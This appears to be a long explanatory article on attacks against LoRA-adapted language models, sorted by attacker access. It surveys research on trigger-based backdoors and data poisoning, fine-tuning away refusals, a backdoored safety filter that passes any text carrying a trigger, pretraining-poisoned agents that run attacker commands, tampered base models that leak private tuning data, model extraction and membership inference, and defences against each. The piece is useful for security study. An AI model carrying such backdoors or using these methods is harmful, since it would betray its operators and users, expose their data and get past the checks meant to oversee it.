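# What attackers can do to adapted language models, by the access they hold

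## What is an adapted language model, and who can change its parts?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. An adapted language model is a general-purpose model with a later modification that fits it to a narrower job, such as drafting insurance letters or turning questions into database queries. Usually the weights of the general model, called the base model, stay unchanged, and the modification is a much smaller set of trained weights, called the adapter. The two run together, but they often come from different organisations, and a third may own the computers they run on. Each of these organisations can change something the others rely on.

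### Why organisations adapt a model instead of building one

Training a base model from scratch takes a large computing cluster and internet-scale text. Few organisations have both, as Li, Zhang and Giannakis note in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026). Others can fine-tune a finished model, which means continuing its training on their own examples.

Even fine-tuning takes a lot of memory if every weight changes. A common rule of thumb is that full fine-tuning needs about 16 GB per billion weights, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 128 GB, far more than an ordinary graphics card holds. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) avoids most of this memory use by training a small number of added or selected weights and freezing the rest. One person can use it to adapt a 7-billion-weight model on a single 24 GB consumer card.

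Storage matters as much as training, and adapters need much less of it than full copies do. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. One full copy takes 350 GB, so a hundred fully fine-tuned versions would take 35 TB. A small adapter takes about 35 MB, so a hundred of them plus one shared base take roughly 354 GB.

### How LoRA works

The method in that calculation is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as the standard way to fine-tune a language model and marks the alternatives as rare, niche or obsolete.

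Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. LoRA leaves such a matrix alone and adds a second, cheaper path beside it:

**h = W0·x + (α/r)·B·A·x**

- **x** is the input to the layer, a list of k numbers.
- **W0** is the frozen base matrix, with d rows and k columns.
- **A** is a trained matrix with r rows and k columns. It squeezes the input down to r numbers.
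- **B** is a trained matrix with d rows and r columns. It expands those r numbers back to d.
- **r** is the rank, a small whole number that the person training the adapter chooses.
- **α** is a constant that, divided by r, sets how strongly the added path counts.
- **h** is the layer's output, a list of d numbers.

Training begins with random values in A and zeros in B, so B·A starts at zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like its base until training changes B. B·A has the same shape as W0, but it can change the output in at most r independent directions, which is what "low-rank" means. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that most new tasks need only a few such directions. On GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

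A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × 4,096 weights in A and the same number in B, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the number in the original matrix.

A whole adapter repeats this for many matrices, so file sizes vary widely. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) quotes Apple's figure of tens of megabytes for a rank-16 adapter on its 3-billion-weight phone model. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) lists a 6.18 GB rank-64 adapter for a version of the Chinese model Qwen3, about a tenth the size of the base model. That base model is a mixture of experts with 128 parallel sub-networks per layer, and the adapter needs separate matrices for each, so a large adapter file is not in itself a warning sign.

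Even a small adapter can change a model substantially. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and worked reasoning, LoRA did equally well. It did worse when the data exceeded what the adapter could store. Even on small sets, it did worse if the adapter modified only the attention matrices, the part of the network that relates words to one another, and in some runs it also did worse when each training step used a large batch of examples. In reinforcement learning, where the model receives a reward for each attempt instead of an example to copy, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. This is less surprising given the company's estimate that 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each yield about 320,000 bits of feedback, while a rank-1 adapter for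 an 8-billion-weight model has some 3 million weights to store them in. A hidden rule or a lost habit of refusing probably needs little capacity by this standard, so an adapter with one percent as many weights as the model can probably change more than its tone.

Older PEFT methods put the trained numbers elsewhere:

- **Prompt tuning** places trained vectors in front of the input, where the model processes them like words although they match no real word. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, needed only 20,480 numbers to put five such vectors in front of an 11-billion-weight model.
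- **Prefix tuning**, which Li and Liang introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), supplies trained vectors at every layer of the network and not just at the input. They trained about 0.1% as many weights as the model contains.
- **Inserted adapter layers** are small new layers inside the network that squeeze the signal through a bottleneck and expand it again. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, added 3.6% more weights per task this way and came within 0.4% of full fine-tuning on a standard set of language tests.

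Engineers first used the word "adapter" for these inserted layers and now use it for LoRA files too. Inserted layers slow the model down because the network must run them in sequence with its other layers. Hu and colleagues measured a delay of 20% to 30% for single short requests on a small model. LoRA avoids this delay if the operator merges its weights into the base model.

### Merged adapters and separately served adapters

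Since B·A has the same shape as W0, an operator can add the scaled product to the base matrix once and save the sum. The merged model runs as fast as the base did, but the adapter is no longer a separate object. According to *PEFT checkpoint format*, Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used adapter library, the result is an ordinary full-size model whose user cannot switch the adapter off or load another beside it. To isolate the change, a recipient would have to obtain the original base weights and subtract them from the merged ones.

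Merging suits a company that runs one adapted model. A host that merged a different adapter for each of n customers would need n complete copies of the base, as Li, Lu and colleagues point out in *CARASERVE* (2024), and graphics memory is too expensive for that. Such hosts therefore keep one base in memory and leave the adapters separate. Each request names an adapter, which the server fetches from ordinary memory if it is not already on the graphics card. This can take tens of milliseconds. The server then computes W0·x for the whole batch of requests, computes B·A·x for each request with that request's own adapter, and adds the results. Text from unrelated customers can be in the same batch, on the same base weights, with different adapters.

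Here, software chooses the adapter for each request. In vLLM, an open-source serving program, the caller puts the adapter's name in the field that normally names a model. An operator can also let the server load new adapters or replace an adapter's weights under the same name while it runs. vLLM's documentation page *LoRA Adapters* warns operators not to enable runtime loading in production outside an "isolated, fully trusted environment". Anyone who can reach that function can change which model other callers get.

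### The parts and the parties

| Part | What it determines | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | General abilities and most trained refusals | The developer of the base model |
| Tuning data | What the adapter learns | The organisation that wants the adaptation, and whoever wrote or collected the examples |
| Adapter file | The change to the base model's behaviour | Whoever trained the adapter and, once it is public, the account that publishes it |
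| Configuration and chat template | Which base to load, where the adapter applies, how messages become model input | The adapter's publisher for the configuration; usually the base developer for the template |
| Serving software | Which adapter answers a request and which filters run | The operator of the servers |

An adapter saved with Hugging Face's library consists of a weights file, a configuration file and a descriptive page that the software does not need. The configuration can name the base model, the rank and the matrices to modify. It also has a field for the exact version of the base, but that field is empty in Hugging Face's example, so the adapter identifies its base only by name. The default format for the weights file, safetensors, stores only numbers. The older format uses pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file, so opening a downloaded adapter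 in that format can endanger the computer as well as the model.

A mistaken setting can corrupt a model's output without any attacker. For certain mixture-of-experts adapters, vLLM accepts the caller's description of how the adapter file arranges its weights without checking that the description is correct. If it is wrong, the model outputs garbage and vLLM gives no error message.

The chat template is a short piece of code that turns a conversation into the single string of text the model receives, with markers to show where each speaker begins. It contains no weights, but every message passes through it, so anyone who edits it can add or remove text without the user seeing the change.

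The example in vLLM's documentation loads Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a base model from Meta, and adds an adapter for writing database queries that a user published on Hugging Face. The adapter's name refers to Spider, a public collection of questions paired with queries. A person who types a question into this system depends on Meta, the people who compiled Spider, the adapter's publisher and a separate server operator, and may know the name of only one of them.

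In commercial fine-tuning services, the customer supplies the data, while the provider holds the base weights and runs the training. With Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, the customer can then download the adapter as a weights file and a configuration file, without the base weights. In other arrangements, the finished adapter stays on the provider's machines.

### The vocabulary of attacks

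A threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. For example, a rival firm might want a shopping assistant to give wrong answers about one product. The firm knows which base model the assistant uses but has never seen the tuning data, and it can publish adapters but cannot access the assistant's servers. A change to the goal, knowledge or capability creates a different problem with different defences. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, add that researchers' assumptions about all three differ widely, which often makes their results hard to compare. Capability depends most directly on who holds which part of the adapted model, and sorting attackers by capability gives four access tiers: query access, fine-tuning access, distribution access and base-model control.

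A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or phrase. Suppose a cookery assistant gives normal recipes until a question contains the trigger word "marigold", and then answers in rhyme. Triggers need not be single words. The security survey by Li and colleagues lists long text templates, topics, a change of language and even numerical vectors that correspond to no text, so trying out suspicious words may not reveal a backdoor.

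Attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. If testers send the cookery assistant 200 questions containing "marigold" and 184 answers rhyme, the rate is 92%. The figure means little without a second test on questions that don't contain the word, because an assistant that rhymed in every answer would also score highly, but its owner would soon notice.

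A backdoor can also be used for defence, as in BackdoorAlign, a method the survey describes. The service provider puts a secret string of 150 random tokens (the fragments of text a model works with) in front of a few examples of safe behaviour, mixes them into the customer's tuning data, and later adds the same string to every incoming request. Eleven such examples were enough to bring safety close to its original level. The defence works only while the provider controls the input, because someone running the model on their own hardware can leave the string out.

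Poisoning means adding chosen examples to training data, or editing weights, to implant unwanted behaviour. It is the usual way to create a backdoor, but a poisoner may only want to make the model worse. Liang and colleagues conclude from theory and experiment that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning does, because it has less room to store the hidden rule, but is more vulnerable to poisoning meant only to degrade performance. They concede that real LoRA training does not strictly follow the idealised mathematics behind their theory. LoRA may also still have enough room to store a backdoor.

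Safeguards are the trained refusals and external filters that stop a model from giving harmful help. Refusals come from the model's weights, so any further training can alter them, whether deliberately or by accident. The change may apply all the time or only when a trigger is present. Filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, and whoever runs the servers controls them. A customer of a hosted service has to get past both safeguards. Someone who downloads the base weights faces only the refusals and can try to train them away in private.

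## How are attackers sorted by access, and is each tier stronger than the last?

An attacker who is a customer of a hosted model and one who has downloaded the weights differ in what they can read, what they can change, when they can change it, and whose copy of the model changes.

| Tier | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can change | When | Whose copy changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
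| Query access | Outputs, and sometimes the probabilities behind them | Their own inputs | After deployment | Nobody's |
| Fine-tuning access | Through a service: the tuned model's outputs and sometimes the adapter file. On downloaded weights: every weight | An adapter and, on downloaded weights, the base as well | After the base model's release | Their own |
| Distribution access | Their own adapter and tuning data, and the public base | The adapter, its configuration and its descriptive page | Before others load the adapter | Every copy that loads the adapter |
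| Base-model control | The base weights and the data behind them | The base weights | Before others adapt the model | Every model that others adapt from that base |

*Who Trained This Adapter?* (2026), a study of how to trace stolen adapters, describes a typical form of query access. An auditor can send a service any inputs but sees only what the interface returns. The auditor knows the public base model but not the adapter's weights, its tuning data or anything that happens inside the server. If the service runs a different version of the base model from the auditor's local copy, the auditor can no longer trust conclusions about the adapter's structure, and neither can an attacker with the same access.

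Attackers with fine-tuning access either train a public model themselves, where nobody can interfere, or have a provider run the training. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) uses both versions. Its attacker trains a LoRA adapter for a public model on harmful examples. One of its defences freezes part of the network during training, which works only if a provider runs the job and can prevent the customer from accessing those weights.

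*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) sets out the limits of distribution access in unusual detail. The attacker, who publishes the adapter, chooses the tuning data and training procedure, can test the finished adapter on any input before release, and writes its description page. But the attacker cannot alter the base weights, which anyone can check against a published hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file). The attacker also cannot tamper with the recipient's software or put text into a particular recipient's prompts.

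A base developer has the whole of pre-release training to work with, but finishes before anyone else's tuning begins.

### How published schemes divide attackers

The most familiar scheme comes from software testing and sorts people by how much of a system they can see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, adapt it for people who inspect AI models:

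- **Black-box access** lets the auditor send inputs and analyse outputs.
- **Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word.
- **De facto white-box access** lets the auditor run any process on the model through an interface, fine-tuning included, but not copy the weights.
- **White-box access** gives the auditor everything, including the weights themselves.

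They add "outside-the-box" access for material about the model, such as code, documentation and training data.

A commercial fine-tuning service looks most like de facto white-box access, since the customer can train the model but can't download it. The match is loose, because de facto white-box access lets someone run any process on the model, while customers of the black-box services described in the security survey by Li and colleagues can only upload data and observe the resulting model's output.

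These categories suit auditors because an auditor who fine-tunes a model doesn't endanger anyone else's copy. But they group together attackers who can affect very different numbers of people. A hobbyist who tunes an open model at home, a publisher whose adapter thousands of people load, and the developer of the base model all have white-box access.

Auditing schemes also disagree about where fine-tuning belongs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, follow Casper and colleagues in counting it as white-box access, the top tier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-, grey- and white-box tiers that each include the one before, but places custom fine-tuning outside them, in an "outside-the-box" category with source code and company documents. Charnock and colleagues also treat time as a resource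 separate from model access and information, with evaluation periods ranging from no time before release to more than 20 business days. Time matters to attackers too, and those who have downloaded the weights can work without a deadline.

Li and colleagues' survey comes closer to the four tiers because it classifies attacks by where the attacker gets in. Its four types are manipulation of training data, white-box access to parameters, distribution of adapters and black-box fine-tuning interfaces. It includes the adapter publisher, whom the box schemes miss. It leaves out attackers who only write prompts, because it covers only attacks that involve changing the weights. "White-box access to parameters" also doesn't separate someone who edits a base model before release from someone who edits a private copy. The survey classifies timing separately, as before, during or after tuning, so a reader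 has to combine the two classifications to tell these two attackers apart.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, lists attackers' capabilities and connects each to the goals it serves, but doesn't rank attackers. For generative models, the capabilities are control of training data, query access, control of the model, and control of resources, meaning documents or web pages that the model will read while it runs. "Model control" covers both public fine-tuning services and open weights, so this scheme too doesn't distinguish whose copy of the model changes. Resource control adds a power that none of the four tiers includes and some attacks require, which is planting text where someone else's model will find it.

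Any scheme that sorts attackers by access is a simplification. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, define access by the material a person holds rather than by their job, since the same organisation can hold different material in different incidents. They warn that access is often partial. An investigator may have the weights without the training data, or logs without the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model). Attackers presumably often have partial access too.

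### Why the tiers do not form a ladder

The table invites the reading that each row is more powerful than the one above. For that to be true, the holder of a higher tier would have to be able to do everything the holder of a lower tier can. If P(X) is the set of things an attacker in tier X can do, a ladder requires

**P(query) ⊆ P(fine-tuning) ⊆ P(distribution) ⊆ P(base control)**

where ⊆ means that the set on the right contains everything in the set on the left.

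Suppose an insurer builds a claims assistant from an open base model and an adapter that a stranger published. The assistant runs on internal servers that only staff can reach. Four people might attack it:

- A dishonest employee can type any sentence into the assistant and read the answer, but can't change its weights.
- A hobbyist who tunes the same base model at home can remove every refusal from the home copy. The insurer's assistant stays as it was.
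- The adapter's publisher can change how the assistant answers every member of staff, but can't send it a single question.
- The base developer can change the model underneath, but did so before the insurer chose an adapter, perhaps before the adapter existed.

The employee and the publisher each have a power the other lacks, so neither is strictly stronger. The same is true of the employee and the base developer. Being able to train one copy of a model doesn't let the hobbyist query another copy, so even the step from the first tier to the second is not a strict increase in power.

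The adapter publisher and the base developer are harder to compare. The developer has wider reach, since every adapter for that base runs on the developer's weights. The publisher knows more, having picked the task, and can test base and adapter together before release, whereas the developer must plant something that still works after training by unknown people on unknown data. A base developer can also publish adapters on a model-sharing site, but this combines two tiers of access and doesn't make one an extension of the other.

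The tiers form a partial order, in which some pairs have a stronger and a weaker member and other pairs have neither. They can nearly be ranked from weakest to strongest when we consider only what people can do to their own copy of one particular open model. Someone who can tune the model can also query it, and someone with the weights can do more to it than a customer of a service that runs the same model. Someone who publishes an adapter has normally trained it and so already has fine-tuning access. The ranking fails when the target is someone else's copy. It can also fail between models, because a hosted model may be more capable than any model available for download, and a restricted version of a strong model may be more useful to an attacker than full control of a weak one.

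Researchers have had the same difficulty comparing attacks. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) tamper with a base model so that its weights store examples from a victim's later tuning data. Their most powerful version requires reading those weights afterwards. Two rival attacks need only queries to the tuned model, but recover less or offer no guarantee of success. Feng and Tramèr call these attacks "incomparable" to their own because they are easier to mount but less devastating.

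### Three goals and the access each one needs

A more useful question than which tier is strongest is which tier is enough for a given purpose.

Some attackers want harmful instructions for their own use that the model would normally refuse to give, so they don't need to affect anyone else's copy. Query access may be enough if some wording gets past the refusals and filters. Fine-tuning access lets them train the refusals away, which is more direct. The ability to publish adds nothing, since the attacker is the only intended user, but what other people publish can help. An attacker who downloads an adapter that already removes refusals doesn't need to train anything. Base-model control would also be enough, but it requires building a model, which makes little sense when a downloaded one could give the same answer after a little tuning.

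To make someone else's model misbehave, an attacker needs distribution access, base-model control or some influence over the data that others train on. Tuning a private copy doesn't help unless other people use it. Query access doesn't let an attacker change the weights, but one who can plant text in a document the model reads may be able to steer a single session.

Attackers prefer a backdoor because owners soon notice constant misbehaviour. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), sampling a few outputs at random easily catches a model that secretly forwards every user's prompt to an attacker's server, but a model that forwards prompts only after a trigger is better hidden.

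But a backdoor does nothing until its trigger reaches the model, and the person who planted the backdoor may be unable to send the trigger. In Lelle's experiment, the adapter turns a model into a security filter that labels incoming text as safe or as an attempt to hijack an AI system. The trigger makes the filter pass anything. The adapter's publisher cannot write into the recipient's prompts, but the backdoor is still useful because the filter reads text from strangers. Anyone who knows the trigger and can submit text can use it, whereas the same backdoor in the insurer's internal assistant might go unused for years. The full attack therefore requires both distribution access and query access, possibly held by different people.

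An attacker who can't query the model can still use resource control, by putting the trigger on a web page or in a shared file and waiting for the model to read it. For backdoors in predictive models, such as image classifiers, NIST says the attacker must control both the training data and the test inputs.

For language models this is now too strict, because the victim can supply the trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to run commands on a computer. Some had a trigger made of rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant. Others were triggered by file paths containing a particular company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's machines. In the largest model, the file-path trigger produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% for the rare characters.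 An attacker who chooses a naturally occurring trigger gives up control over when the backdoor fires, but no longer needs access to the finished system.

The trigger need not be part of the input. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning the model activates the backdoor. In Li and colleagues' survey, the base developer prepares the weights so that a customer's ordinary tuning brings out the hidden behaviour, with no later action by the developer. The experiments covered models of up to 3 billion weights, and success fell sharply when the customer's task conflicted with the hidden behaviour. Base developers usually face this kind of limitation because someone else decides what happens to the model next.

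For stealing private tuning data, being able to read the adapted model's weights matters more than being able to change them. If the victim has published the adapter, a thief can download it and look for traces of the data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) studies an attacker who has the adapted model's weights but doesn't know the training settings or even the subject of the data. The attacker tries to decide whether a particular example was in the training set, which is called membership inference. This can confirm a suspicion that a medical record the attacker already holds was used in training, but it can't produce a record the attacker doesn't have.

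If the victim keeps the adapter private and offers only a chat service, combining tiers can recover much more. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the attacker controls the base model first and gets query access later. Before releasing the base model, the attacker trains it to repeat questions from its training data when it receives a special request. The victim then tunes the model on private data and opens it to the public. When the attacker sends the request, the model repeats questions from the victim's data.

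The attack requires both tampering and queries. The attacker has no access to the private data while preparing the base model, so they must query the tuned model to collect it. Queries without tampering recover much less. When Zhang and colleagues sent the same request to an untampered 7-billion-weight model after tuning, its answers matched the real questions less than half as well on average. With the tampering, they recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 questions word for word in realistic conditions. The attack also requires the customer's software to train the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. The attacker doesn't control this setting, but several common training programs use it by default.

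How much an attacker gains from tampering also depends on their access to the model after tuning. When Feng and Tramèr could read the final weights, they reconstructed dozens of tuning examples from language and image models. With queries alone, they could tell perfectly whether a given example was in the data, but extracted whole examples only from simple models. They assumed that the victim retrains the entire network, and left LoRA to later work. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested LoRA in another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*. They also poisoned the base model and then queried the victim's service, but tried only to learn whether particular examples were in the tuning data.

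An adapter publisher could carry out such a theft in place of the base developer only if the victim kept training the published adapter on private data. Otherwise, the adapter is never exposed to that data during training.

Such combinations are normal in computer security. MITRE, a US non-profit whose ATLAS catalogue records methods of attacking AI systems, notes that an adversary may use different levels of model access at different points in one attack. A tier that looks harmless alone may therefore complete an attack when combined with another. For example, a public chat window reveals little by itself, but it is enough to complete Zhang and colleagues' attack if the base model came from a malicious developer.

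### Attackers who fall between the tiers

Some attackers write data that others train on. Hu and colleagues' attacker can only add documents to the text that a developer collects from the internet, up to 0.1% of the total. In their 100-billion-token experiment, that is 100 million tokens. The attacker doesn't know the model's design, the other training data or the later tuning, and can't test the model before its release.

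Data poisoners are best grouped with the attackers who control the component trained on the poisoned data. Poisoning a base model's training text gives an attacker a weak form of base-model control, and slipping examples into an adapter's tuning data gives a weak form of the adapter publisher's power. The poisoner reaches the same copies as the stronger attacker, but knows less and cannot set the final weights. Poisoners still matter because far more people can post on the internet than can release a base model. Li and colleagues call the ability to insert malicious training examples the most common assumption in current research.

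A partner in joint training is harder to place in the four tiers, none of which includes a view of training while it happens. In *VeilTune* (2026), one party owns private examples, the other owns a private adapter, and they train the adapter together without showing each other what they own. While following the rules, the data owner may try to get a working copy of the adapter, and the adapter's owner may try to get the examples. In federated learning, many participants train one model by sending updates to a central server, which combines them. NIST counts a participant who sends malicious updates as having model control. The server can see individual updates as they arrive, and Feng and Tramèr describe their own attacker as weaker because it sees only the finished model. The server can also tamper with the model it hands out, and *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes a hidden data-stealing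 layer that still works when the participants train with LoRA.

A contractor who trains an adapter for a customer can also attack through the training code. NIST notes that whoever controls this code can insert a backdoor, which is a particular concern when an organisation outsources training to someone with more computing power. The customer may check every training example and still receive an altered model.

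The server operator fits this ordering worst. An operator can read prompts and answers, swap the adapter, remove a filter or change the text before the model receives it, and can do so after every other party has finished. Other threat models rule out these powers to keep the problem manageable. Lelle assumes that the publisher can't alter the recipient's software, and *Who Trained This Adapter?* excludes any compromise of the host. But ranking the operator above an attacker who controls the base model would be misleading, because an operator affects only the systems that run on its own machines, while a base-model developer can affect thousands of systems on other people's machines.

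A model can also have more than one operator. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes deployments that split one model between several devices, or between a device and a data centre. The model's intermediate results then travel over a network, and someone who intercepts them may be able to reconstruct the user's prompt without query access.

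## What can an attacker gain by queries alone?

Every customer of a hosted model has query access, so an operator can't withdraw it without closing the service. An attacker may use it to try to copy the adapter, learn about the data it was trained on, or get answers the model should refuse.

### Copying what the adapter does

A company that has paid for good tuning data may keep its adapter on its own servers and sell only the answers. An attacker can collect those answers and train a substitute on them, an attack known as model extraction. The attacker doesn't need the company's data, because the service supplies an answer to any input, including an invented one. In symbols, the attacker looks for the adapter Δ that minimises

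**the average, over inputs x, of D(F(x), F′(x; Δ))**

- **F(x)** is the service's answer to x.
- **F′(x; Δ)** is the answer of the attacker's own base model with the adapter Δ.
- **D** measures how far apart the two answers are, and is zero when they agree.

If the service uses a public base model, the attacker already has everything except the adapter.

This procedure doesn't recover the adapter file itself. A LoRA adapter affects the output only through the product B·A, and for any invertible matrix R with r rows and r columns,

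**B·A = (B·R)·(R⁻¹·A)**

because R and R⁻¹ cancel. In a rank-1 adapter, R is a single number, so doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A changes nothing that a user could observe. Infinitely many pairs of matrices give identical answers, and no number of queries can single out the pair that the owner trained. Even the product may stay uncertain, since two different adapters can agree on every question the attacker happened to ask. This doesn't protect the owner much. As Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, a thief has no need of the original matrices.

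The clearest measurements of how good a copy can be come from image classifiers. In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) attacked a vision model with rank-4 adapters for five tasks, such as recognising bird species or indoor scenes. The attacker knew the category names but had none of the training pictures, so they generated synthetic ones and sent up to 10,000 to the service. The study's "attack success rate" is the copy's accuracy as a percentage of the original's. When the attacker used the same base model as the service, the better of two versions of the attack reached 86% to 97%, depending on the task. With a different base, the range was 49% to 76%. The abstract attributes the best figure, 96.6%, to attacks with a different base, but the results show that it belongs to the same-base case.

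Keeping the base model secret therefore seems to help, though perhaps by less than these numbers suggest. The attacker's alternative base model was trained on fewer images, so part of the gap may come from a weaker starting point.

For language models the evidence is harder to interpret, because the output is free text and a copy can resemble it in many ways. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six extraction methods under matched conditions. The victim was a Llama model with 70 billion weights that returned only text. The attacker had 1,000 queries and trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on the answers. The six copies averaged between 56% and 61% on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Their ranking depended on the measure. A method that keeps only the bare answer from each response came within a tenth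 of a point of the best test average, but its copy resembled the victim's output least, with a similarity score of 0.07 against 0.35 for the closest copy.

More queries barely helped. The simplest method, which trains directly on the victim's responses, averaged 60.7% after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. One explanation is that the smaller model, which was from the same family and already tuned to follow instructions, had most of these abilities before the first query. If so, general tests are a poor measure of theft. They would be even worse for an adapter, whose value lies in a narrow skill that such tests don't cover. The victims in this benchmark were whole models without private adapters, so the results are only indirect evidence of how easily an attacker could copy an adapter.

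### What the answers reveal about the adapter's structure

Yao and colleagues study what an observer can learn about an adapter without copying it. They send each input to both the service and a local copy of the public base model, then subtract one set of output scores from the other. If the service uses the same base, the difference comes from the adapter. A classifier then predicts from patterns in these differences which PEFT method the owner used and whether the rank is low, medium or high.

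Most of the tests used BERT and its relatives, small models that sort text into categories. When the service returned its full numerical scores, the classifier identified the method in 8 of 12 cases on BERT and 21 of 24 on a related model. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The classifier was less reliable at identifying rank, getting 8 of 9 cases right on BERT but only 4 of 9 on one task with a newer model, which is consistent with guessing among three options.

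When the service returned only a label, the classifier did no better than chance. It also did poorly on models that write freely, because once the adapted model and the base choose different words, each continues from a different text, and the later differences no longer reflect the adapter alone. When Yao and colleagues restricted an 8-billion-weight Llama model to one-token answers and could see its scores, the classifier identified the method correctly in all 36 cases and the rank in all 27. A service that returns one-word verdicts with confidence scores may therefore reveal more about its adapter than a chatbot does.

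Knowing the structure helped attackers little. On the classification tasks, which allowed between 100 and 5,000 queries, an attacker who first used queries to find the structure needed 200 to agree with the service 80% of the time, whereas plain copying needed 100. In a separate comparison that gave each method the same number of queries, the structure-guided copy answered 35.6% of questions correctly on a task with three possible answers, which is hardly better than guessing. A copy made by ordinary extraction and then converted into an adapter reached 51.7%, compared with 72.2% for the original adapter, but took about four and a half times as much training as the structure-guided copy.

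The method was better at recognising a particular adapter. It had to decide whether two services with the same task, base model, PEFT method and rank ran the same private adapter or two trained separately. At a setting that caught 95% of true matches, it wrongly matched 10% of the other pairs. An owner could use this to look for a stolen adapter if the suspect service shows its full scores. The test covered only five adapters, too few to support an accusation against a stranger.

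All of this assumes the local base is the one the service runs. Yao and colleagues tested mismatches by changing only the local copy. They stored its weights less precisely, swapped the component that splits text into tokens, or trained it for up to 100 more steps. The classifier still identified the method every time. Its accuracy on rank ranged from 63% to 82%, compared with 71% for an exact match, so small mismatches did no clear harm. But a test designed to detect a mismatch did no better than chance, so an outsider can't tell whether the mismatch is small.

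The classifier failed more badly on adapter types it had not seen in training. It classified all 15 cases of DoRA, a close variant of LoRA, as ordinary LoRA.

### Defences against copying

The simplest defence is to return less detail. Rounding the scores to two decimals, or hiding all but the highest, did not measurably change what Yao and colleagues could infer. Returning only labels made their method no better than chance, but usefulness fell by 0.167 on their scale from 0 to 1. Returning only labels also hides the adapter's structure more than its function. When Wang and colleagues' service returned labels without probabilities, the accuracy of one copied bird classifier fell from 75% to 67%, and some copies built on a different base model improved slightly.

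Wang and colleagues also tried to confuse the attacker by training two adapters to do the same task while disagreeing as much as possible, then picking one at random for each query. On the bird task with a shared base, this lowered the accuracy of their simpler attack by 23 percentage points. A version that chose its queries more carefully lost fewer than 10 points. Training the adapters to disagree also makes it harder to keep both accurate, and a customer may get different answers to the same question.

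Operators can also look for suspicious traffic. Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on batches of 50 queries. Two of them flagged every batch from an attack that generates its own templates and follow-up questions, but only 0% and 5% of batches from an attack that draws its questions from a pool made up mostly of real user prompts. The third detector missed nearly every attack batch and falsely flagged one of the four innocent batches in the test. With only four innocent batches, the other two detectors' lack of false alarms is weak evidence that they would not flag paying customers.

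Another kind of defence alters the model's answers so that they are less useful for training a copy. Liu and colleagues tested nine combinations of defence and attack. The largest drop in the copy's average test score was 3.5 percentage points, and in two combinations the score rose. The researchers did not measure the effect on customers, who would also receive the altered answers.

An operator can try to prove copying afterwards, rather than prevent it, by hiding a statistical mark in the answers and looking for it in a suspect model. One such detector gave very strong evidence, a p-value of about 3 in 100 million, for a copy trained on marked answers. It gave nearly the same p-value for a copy trained on unmarked answers, so the mark can't have caused the result.

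Rate limits look weak against attacks that need so few queries. A business customer could easily send 1,000 queries in a day, and an attacker can spread them over several accounts. Yao and colleagues tested one form of throttling, aimed at runs of slightly altered inputs, and it neither changed their results nor reduced usefulness.

### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference works because a model usually assigns higher probability to text it was trained on. The attacker takes a record, such as a patient's letter, computes the probability the model assigns to it, and guesses that the record was in the training set if that probability passes some threshold. Any model assigns high probability to ordinary phrases, so better attacks compare the result with the probability that the untuned base model assigns to the same record. *LoRA-Leak* found that this comparison consistently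 strengthened the attacks. The comparison is easy to make against LoRA because an adapter's published files usually name its base model.

An attack can find every member by labeling every record a member, so its hit rate means little without its false-positive rate, the share of non-members it labels as members. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) fixes the false-positive rate at 1% and compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same collection of news articles. The table shows the share of members that the attack found.

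| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 99.0% | 17.6% |

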